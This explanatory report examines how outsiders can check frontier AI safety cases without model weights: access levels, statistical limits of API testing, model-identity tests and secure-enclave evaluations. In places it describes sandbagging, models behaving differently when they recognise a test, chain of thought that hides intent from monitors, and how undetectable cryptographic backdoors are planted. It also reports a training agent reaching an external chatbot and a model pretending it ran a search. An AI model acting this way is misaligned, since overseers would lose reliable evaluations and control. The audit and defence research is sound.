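# What outside researchers can verify about an AI safety case without holding the model's weights

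## What a safety case claims and how outsiders can examine it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Builders of nuclear plants and aircraft have long written them, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have recently begun to adopt the idea. The party that wants to use or sell a system normally writes its safety case, so readers have good reason to want someone else to check it.

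Outside researchers almost never get a copy of the AI model they are checking. A model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, so developers keep the weights on their own servers. Researchers instead send the model questions, ask the developer to run computations for them, or read documents and interview staff. How much of a safety case they can confirm this way depends on its claims.

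### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the level of safety the system must reach. In the paper's sketch of a case for a present-day model, the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below one in ten million. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, imply that the system meets the objective. The evidence supports the lowest claims in the hierarchy and can include test results or reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave. The scope specifies who may use the model, which safeguards must be in place, and how long the argument holds. In the sketch, the developer must write a new case once the model improves beyond a built-in buffer, which includes a year of expected gains from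 better prompting and better software around the model.

The developer bears the burden of proof, and the system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. The developer has to explain why the tests performed and the standards followed mean that the risk is low, not just list them. An outsider can therefore question whether the evidence is correct and whether, even if correct, it supports the developer's claim.

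Buhl and colleagues recount that safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to think through the safety of their own systems, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. Safety cases have critics too, who warn that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that the document can create false confidence. Evidence that safety cases work is thin, though most practitioners think they do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls them "structured, defensible arguments". The word "defensible" matters because an argument is untested if nobody is in a position to challenge it.

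Two frameworks from 2024, one by Clymer and colleagues and the other by Buhl and colleagues, adapted safety cases to frontier AI. The second uses the first's "inability argument", which holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. For more capable models, Buhl and colleagues expected developers to argue instead that the safeguards are effective, or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make these two arguments reliably, and they did not claim that their sketch would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

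Developers now use the term "safety case" for training as well as for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, starts from the position that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

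OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed two months later and divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised the procedure in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it does not think it can yet count on the model to behave well. After release, it relies more on the model's behaviour and the controls around it. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Outside testers examine only the most capable models, before public release, so most of the review that decides whether a model advances happens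 inside the company.

### Weights, activations and chain of thought

Training sets the weights, and they then normally stay fixed while the model works. To process a text, the model turns it into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Much simplified, each layer computes

h′ = f(W h)

where W stands for that layer's weights, h for the numbers arriving from the layer below, f for a fixed simple function, and h′ for the numbers passed on to the layer above. The values of h are the activations. W is the same for every user and every question, whereas the activations are new for each input and vanish unless somebody records them. Researchers also compute gradients, which measure how much an output would shift if a weight or an activation changed slightly.

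The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out in ordinary text before it answers. Anyone can read it if the developer shows it, but for any given model, it is an open question whether that text matches what happens in the model's activations.

An outsider without the weights cannot run the model on their own machine, test it in private, or return to it after the developer has withdrawn it. They can still learn the results of computations that use the weights if someone else runs them. For example, the developer can record the activations for a thousand chosen inputs and share them, or train a temporary copy further on data that the outsider supplies, without releasing the weights. But the outsider depends on the custodian (the body that holds the weights and decides who may work with them), which can usually see requests and can refuse them. The outsider also needs some reason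 to believe that the model being used is the one described in the safety case.

### An invented safety case

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model for one year and also use it as a programming agent on the company's own code. The developer's safety case rests on four claims.

- **Claim A.** The model lacks a dangerous biology capability, even under strong elicitation. (Elicitation is effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of.)
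- **Claim B.** Probes find no deception. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, here to detect when the model is being deceptive.
- **Claim C.** The developer filtered hazardous documents out of the training data, and never trained the chain of thought to look innocent.
- **Claim D.** The monitor catches at least 95% of sabotage attempts. The monitor is a second model that reads the agent's actions and reasoning and flags misconduct.

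Claim A is an inability argument. Claim B concerns what the model is inclined to do, Claim C concerns events that ended before any outsider arrived, and Claim D is an argument about safeguards.

The four claims depend on one another. If the model is sandbagging, performing below its real ability because it is being tested, then its low biology scores are weak evidence for Claim A, and the developer will cite Claim B to rule that out. Claim D similarly depends on the second half of Claim C. OpenAI's own example, as 日本時事新聞 reported it, is that a model that writes its intention to cheat in its chain of thought is easier to monitor than one that does not. If training has taught the model to keep such intentions out of the text, a monitor's high catch rate on test cases may not carry over to real ones.

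### Five forms of access

Anyone with an account can use a public API to send text to a model on the developer's servers and read what comes back, with the developer's filters between them and the model. Extended API access can include several things that customers do not get: the unsummarised chain of thought, the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word fragment it reads or writes), a version of the model that does not refuse, or fine-tuning, which is further training on data the outsider chooses.

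A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated environment whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software was loaded. An enclave can give outsiders reason to believe that a particular program ran on a particular model without revealing more of the model than an API does.

With remote code execution, outside researchers write analysis code and the custodian runs it on the model or the data. The code may read activations or compute gradients. The custodian reviews the results before they leave the protected environment and sends the researchers only those that pass this output check.

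The last form of access is to documents and staff, and includes training records, internal test reports and interviews. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a version in which outside organisations work in a secure environment on the company's premises. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access the company's chief executive had promised.

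*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) suggests, as a rule of thumb, ranking access arrangements by how close they bring an auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving resources aside. That explains fairly well why developers are reluctant to grant strong access. The paper treats querying the trained model as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, which seems right. But its claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice is too strong, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers.

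### Black box, white box and outside the box

Most auditors describe access in terms that come from software testing by way of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access means choosing inputs and reading outputs. White-box access means full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the freedom to fine-tune it. Grey-box access covers anything in between, such as access to token probabilities or some of the activations. The paper adds outside-the-box access, which is information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, training data, methods and internal test results.

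They argue against relying on black-box tests partly because there are far too many possible inputs to cover. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and the results reflect those guesses. The tests can miss rare failures, including backdoors, where a hidden trigger switches the model to different behaviour. A black-box tester also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. When a question about a pathogen produces a refusal, the tester may not know whether the model or a filter in front of it refused, which matters a great deal for Claim A. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, say more bluntly that black-box evaluation mostly comes down to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe".

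For an outsider without the weights, the most important category is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors indirectly run any process they like on the system but not copy its parameters. In their table of the techniques each kind of access permits, copying the parameters is the only difference between white-box and de facto white-box access. Both allow gradient-guided attacks, study of the model's internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning. In principle, then, an auditor who doesn't hold the weights can use all the same techniques as one who does. In practice, a custodian who must approve each program and each result may approve few.

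According to the same table, only outside-the-box access lets an auditor evaluate training data and methods, which matters for Claim C. An auditor could hold every weight of the model and still lack the records that show which documents the developer removed before training. Deeper access to the model does not provide knowledge of its history, so "documents and staff" does not really belong at the deep end of a single scale. Definitions of white-box access vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the source code and the training procedure, so when an audit is described as "white-box", it is still necessary to ask what the auditors received.

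### Three access levels

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access to the model, information about it, and time as separate quantities, then combine them into three levels. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves the details open. The researchers propose the three levels to define the Code's phrases "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative".

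| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; versions saved during training; a version without refusals; chain of thought; filters on or off | Topics and sources excluded from training; system prompt (the developer's standing instructions); the company's assertions about its own tests; safeguards and their measured performance | At least 20 business days |
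| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token log-probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses | AL1, plus a detailed description of internal test methods and of tool and run-time settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | AL2, plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom objective, direct access to filters | AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

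When Charnock and colleagues wrote, the access evaluators got in practice fell short of even the lowest row of the table. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues thought frontier companies could clearly provide AL2, and they knew of no case in which external evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model. AL3 does not require handing over the weights, since the developer can offer its tools through an API or on site.

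The levels are designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, so only Claim A of the four invented claims fits them well. Evaluators can seriously challenge it at AL1 by testing the version without refusals, and can challenge it more strongly at AL2 by fine-tuning the model on biology to see whether hidden ability appears. Testing Claim B requires AL3, because a probe needs activations. For Claim C, evaluators learn at AL1 which topics the developer says it excluded, and at AL3 they get a breakdown of the data and an account of how the developer curated it, but no level lists a record of how the developer rewarded the chain of thought. For Claim D, AL1 provides performance figures for the safeguards and AL3 allows direct tests of the input and output filters, but the levels do not mention monitors that watch a programming agent for sabotage, which are different from these filters.

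### Four things people call verification

Strictly speaking, verifying a claim means confirming it with a check whose outcome the developer cannot choose. In everyday use, the word covers at least four activities, and a safety case can pass one while failing another. In a hypothetical example for Claim D, the developer reports 192 catches in 200 staged sabotage attempts, a rate of 96%.

An outsider can repeat the test by running the same monitor on the same 200 attempts, or preferably on fresh ones, and checking whether the rate is about the same. This requires the version of the model that the developer tested, so Charnock and colleagues ask for stable access that continues after the developer updates it.

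Another check is to confirm that the computation took place as described. An attestation might show that this exact monitor processed these exact 200 transcripts and flagged 192 of them. That would rule out a fabricated result or a swapped monitor, but it wouldn't show whether the 200 attempts were any good.

Judging whether the result supports the claim takes reasoning that hardware cannot replace. With 200 attempts, a 95% confidence interval around 96% runs from roughly 92% to 98%, so the true rate could well be below the promised 95%. The interval also applies only to attempts of the kind in the sample. If staff wrote all 200 in an afternoon, a capable model's own attempts might look nothing like them.

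The last question is whether the safety case is complete, since a developer might run five batches of tests and report only the best. Charnock and colleagues raise this worry about selective reporting. They also describe a subtler version, in which companies publish results only with safeguards switched on, which makes the system look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. As an example of how limited the remedy can be, they cite OpenAI's assurance to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is informative, because a false one could be discovered later and would harm the company, but OpenAI chose what it would say.

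It is especially hard to establish that the evidence is complete when a safety case makes claims about monitors. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has disclosed that on 20 September 2026 a training agent sent a question to an external chatbot through a flaw in the network set-up, and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. The incident is on record because the monitor caught it. An incident that the monitor missed would leave no such entry, and even perfect access to the model's activations would not help an outsider learn of it.

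## What can be proved by querying a model through an API

An outsider who can only send inputs and read outputs can refute a safety claim far more easily than confirm one. Claim A in the invented safety case is that the model lacks a dangerous biology capability. If a tester can repeatedly get the model to write a working protocol for a dangerous pathogen, the claim is false. No number of harmless answers proves it true, because the next question might succeed, but harmless answers do limit how common failures can be.

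### What a run of clean answers shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester sends n inputs chosen independently and at random. The chance that every answer is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

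p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 answers without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service that handles ten million queries a day could still fail up to about 10,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than about once a day, the tester would need 30 million answers without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reversed the calculation to find how often a flawed model would pass with no failures.

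| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Sets of this size will usually expose a failure that happens once in a hundred tries, but they are very unlikely to expose one that happens once in 100,000. For a catastrophic capability, those rare failures may be the ones that matter.

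The formula also assumes independent inputs, which test sets rarely contain. Test writers tend to produce many variants of a few templates, and a model that handles one variant well probably handles the others well too. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated. With 25 variants and a ρ of only 0.1, 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300. Outsiders often can't make even this rough correction from what developers publish. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counted 4 out of 328 prompts as having a harmful result. The model had answered each prompt five times, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per answer.

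More refined statistics do not change the fact that queries can prove a model is flawed but cannot prove it is flawless. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that when a tester sees no failures, the lower end of the confidence interval for the failure rate stays at zero, so the data are consistent with both a perfect model and a slightly flawed one. They get a useful lower limit for a single prompt by using the model's internal activations to steer its answers towards harmful wording, but an ordinary API does not expose activations. Even with that access, a lower limit above zero on the chance of harm would only prove that the model is flawed.

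### When the bound does not hold

The bound applies to real use only if the test inputs resemble real inputs. Kaur gives a counterexample in which all the failures fall on a kind of input that users send constantly but the test almost never includes, so a clean test places no limit on failures in use. When Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users, and the test prompts may well be closer to what attackers send.

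Outsiders rarely have a developer's logs, but they may be able to use public chats instead to predict how often a model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the opening turns of past ChatGPT conversations, had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Using OpenAI's recent logs, their predictions of misbehaviour rates after release were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44. However, WildChat came from ChatGPT users and may suit OpenAI's models better than others. Even with the private logs, the researchers underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They also note that a failure that occurs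 once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a simulation of one million.

The bound also describes average inputs, whereas an attacker will look for the worst ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how bad the worst query would be. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would produce the forbidden answer, even if it usually refused. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. The method assumes that attackers draw their queries from the same source as the testers and do not learn from failed attempts. Most of the experiments also relied on token probabilities, which many APIs withhold.

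Other researchers have reduced the number of queries needed. *Importance sampling* draws more of the harmful answers and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 1,000 samples drawn this way mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues needed only text access and as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a prompt sets off an extremely long answer. But they generated the prompts from the vocabulary of a second model and warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

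Skilled attackers can learn more about a model from each attempt than a tester can from each prompt on a fixed list. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers from a passive test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But the tester has to know the 90% figure, which means trying the same campaign on a model known to have the capability. Few laboratories report having done this.

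Finally, the model has to behave the same way with testers as it does with other users. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, answers that show no problems are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

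### Rare triggers and undetectable backdoors

Random testing is least effective against a hidden trigger. Suppose someone has trained a model to drop its safeguards whenever a message contains one particular string of eight letters and digits. Ignoring case, there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, such strings. Trying them all at ten million a day would take more than 700 years, and a test of 3,000 random strings would have about one chance in a billion of finding the trigger. The bound of 1 in 1,000 would still be correct, since failures on random strings are far rarer than that, but anyone who knew the string could make the model fail every time.

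Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide the trigger even from a tester who adapts each query to the last answer. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. However many queries the bank makes, it will not find an application on which the model differs from an honestly trained one.

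The construction relies on digital signatures. One person holds a secret key for signing messages, and anyone can use a public key to check a signature but not to produce one. The trainer adds a small component to the model that treats each input as a message followed by a possible signature and checks that signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model answers them normally.

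A tester who queries the model can discover the backdoor only by submitting an input with a valid signature, which they would have to forge without the secret key. Any efficient method of finding the backdoor would therefore also break the signature scheme. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Even a tester who had seen many triggering inputs could not make a new one.

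Fine-tuning through the API may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to modify any network so that ordinary further training leaves it unchanged. An outsider who expects fine-tuning to work would be suspicious of a model that never responded to it, so a cheating developer could not use this method on them.

Access to the weights helps, but only partly. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), an inspector can easily discover the signature check in the weights. That would expose the developer, although the inspector still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor. For two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly drawn weights, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that stay hidden even from an inspector who examines every weight and all the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm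 on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To distinguish these from untampered random numbers, an inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

Those networks are very different from a frontier model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, but a trained model's weights follow no known formula. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports a weakness in one of the two constructions: people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly than the key holder's do.

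Bogdanov and colleagues built a stronger version for deep networks. It lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output, and an inspector with unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of telling the backdoored network from an honest one. The network must meet three conditions:

- its first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input;
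- the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a set range.

Language models do not normally have a fixed random first layer, so the result does not directly apply to them. Researchers have proposed a method that would cover language models, but it depends on a form of program scrambling that remains impractical. Nobody has shown either that a practical backdoor in today's frontier models could survive full inspection or that inspection would find every backdoor. It has been proved, however, that no number of API queries can rule out a backdoor if the developer is willing to cheat.

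### Replies to the theorem

One reply is that most attackers do not control training as completely as the proof assumes. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by the same procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

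This result helps against strangers who plant text on the web, but less against a developer, who can edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. The defender in the proof also has the weights and a supply of triggering examples, and an outsider with an API has no obvious way to get either.

Another reply is to remove backdoors without looking for them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, and the user never submits the original question, so nobody can have prepared a wrong answer to it. Each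 of the three calls is wrong 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer almost certainly gives the right one.

The method needs only queries, which makes it attractive to outsiders. But the user must know enough about the correct answers to break a question into random pieces and combine the results, and it is hard to see how anyone would do this with a question about a pathogen. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the method works when the correct answers lie close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that it could one day work for real models. Even if it did, it would make a model safer to use, but an outsider would not learn from it whether the developer had planted anything.

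The 2022 paper proposed a simpler defence, which is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker can change an input. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design the backdoor to survive it.

### Which model is answering

All of these tests measure whichever model answers the queries, which may not be the one the safety case describes. A provider might serve a different model to save money, or because it has updated the model since the tests. Asking the model what it is does not reliably identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three models a system prompt saying they were LLaMA, made by Meta, and the models became much less likely to identify themselves correctly. When asked for technical details such as their size, models answered correctly less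 than 5% of the time.

Statistical tests compare the answers themselves. The best known comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the API and to a trusted reference copy of the model, then computes

D = S(reference, reference) + S(API, API) − 2 S(reference, API)

where S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, measured by how many positions hold the same token. If both sets of answers come from the same model, the averages agree and D is close to zero. By shuffling answers between the two sets and recomputing D many times, the tester learns how large a value chance alone would produce.

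In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia, about ten answers per prompt from each source, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The median detection rate was 77.4% when the provider had quantised the model (stored its weights with fewer digits to save memory) or added a hidden watermark to its text. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantisation, but it could often detect fine-tuning after only 42 training steps.

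"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints were flagged because their outputs differed from those of the weights Meta had published. If all 31 had served those weights, the test's 5% false-alarm rate would have led to only one or two flags.

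Cai and colleagues got weaker results. On smaller models, the same test usually caught quantisation only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling quantised models from the originals. A provider can make detection harder by sending only some queries to the cheaper model, and *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies this as the most economically important case.

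Tests can also flag honest providers. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit with 80 samples flagged a real change of model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, 8% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when it ran with a different level of reasoning effort. Providers often don't document such settings, so an outsider who sees a flag may not know what caused it.

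A tester can check for unannounced updates by saving a model's answers and comparing them with new ones a month later. The comparison may show that something has changed, but not whether the change affects safety. A new system prompt can change the answers a great deal while the weights stay the same. A filter may return the same refusal to hazardous questions whichever model is behind it, which would hide a change of model. A test on harmless Wikipedia text will miss the filter, because the filter leaves such text alone.

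The hardest requirement for an outsider to meet is a trusted reference. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and *API-TAIL* relies on this. For closed models, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the developers' official APIs as the reference for testing "shadow" APIs, which resell access to the models. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones. The paper cautions that passing the test would not have certified a reseller as faithful. The official API is a sensible reference for checking a reseller, but in a safety case the claim being checked is the developer's own. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many existing methods assume access that outside auditors of commercial services do not have.

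An outsider who tests a model before release can save its answers and compare them with those of the public version. A close match would be evidence that the public is getting the model the outsider tested, but it would not show that the developer used this model to produce the results in the safety case. Cai and colleagues found that token probabilities allow a stronger comparison than text alone, but the provider decides whether to reveal them.

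A provider can also cheat by recognising likely test queries and sending only those to the genuine model. Testers can disguise their queries as ordinary traffic, but the provider still controls which machine handles each query. Partly for this reason, Cai and colleagues suggest using hardware that can prove which model it is running.

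## How a secure enclave lets outsiders test a model they cannot see

An outsider who tests a model over an API faces two problems. The developer decides which model answers, and the developer's servers receive every question in readable form. A model trained on those questions will score better than it should. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong signs of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. Developers can promise by contract not to store the questions, but evaluators cannot check whether they keep that promise.

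A secure enclave can avoid both problems. The developer puts in the model's weights, and the outsider puts in the questions. Neither can see inside the enclave, and an attestation identifies the software running there.

### How the hardware identifies the software

The operator of an ordinary rented computer can read everything in its memory. They can also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back invented results. Intel and AMD sell processors designed to prevent both.

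The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. An operator who inspects the memory finds only scrambled data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that the operator can still see which parts of the memory the program uses.

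To identify the software, the chip relies on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. Software starts in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, and the fingerprint of each layer goes into a running total before that layer takes control:

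m′ = H(m, H(c))

Here c is the layer about to start, H is the hash function, m is the total so far and m′ is the new total. A change to any layer changes the final value. The chip signs that value, and the signed report is the attestation.

An outsider who has only a fingerprint can confirm that some fixed program is running, but not which one. To identify it, they need source code they can read and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file and so the same fingerprint. The chip's firmware is closed, so they have to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

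Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own protection. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's protected mode encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU and, on machines with several GPUs, the links between them. An outsider then checks a signed report from the main processor and another from the GPU.

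### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an outside laboratory has 400 questions that it wants to keep secret, and it wants to use them to check Claim A of the invented safety case, that the model lacks a dangerous biology capability. The steps below combine the procedure of Trask and colleagues with a similar one from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

1. The two sides agree on the code. The developer supplies the program that runs the model, and the laboratory supplies the program that asks and scores the questions. Each can give the other a mock model or mock questions to develop against. Each side reads the other's code, since a program inside the enclave could otherwise send its secrets out.
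2. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
3. The chip measures the software as it loads. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, and the chip signs a report that contains the software's fingerprint and the enclave's public key.
4. Each side checks the report for itself. It verifies the manufacturer's signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. It also looks for a random number that it has just sent, which rules out an old report.
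5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights and the laboratory encrypts the questions so that only this enclave can decrypt them. A developer can also leave the decryption key with a cloud key service that releases it only to an enclave with the right attestation, an option described in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and questions, computes a fingerprint of each, and runs the test.
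7. The enclave sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients, with a signed statement that links them to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. It then shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The first step is difficult when the code is itself a trade secret, so Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A model is a long series of additions, multiplications and other elementary operations, none of which reveals anything on its own. Software in the enclave can therefore check that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network.

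| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The visible test code, that the test ran, and the results if both sides agreed to share them | The questions and the model's answers |
| Laboratory | The results, the visible code that runs the model, and the fingerprint of the weights | The weights |
| Operator of the machine | That an enclave is running, for how long, and how it uses memory | The weights, questions and answers |
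| Public | Any signed result that the two sides publish | Everything else |

The two sides also need to limit what counts as a result, because sufficiently detailed output could give away the weights.

### Trials with and without secret weights

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

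Schnabl and colleagues built their 2025 prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's public Llama 3.1 model, compressing its weights to fit, and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version of the same model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the GPU. Most of this difference came from the missing GPU, since the same work on the same kind of processor without an enclave cost $2.61. They expected a version with protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five.

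Neither earlier trial put a developer's secrets at risk. The first that did used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. Google announced it on 27 August 2026 in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The evaluation non-profit AVERI tested the model with prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, taken from the reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate. No model had processed these prompts before. AVERI staff decrypted and judged the answers. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

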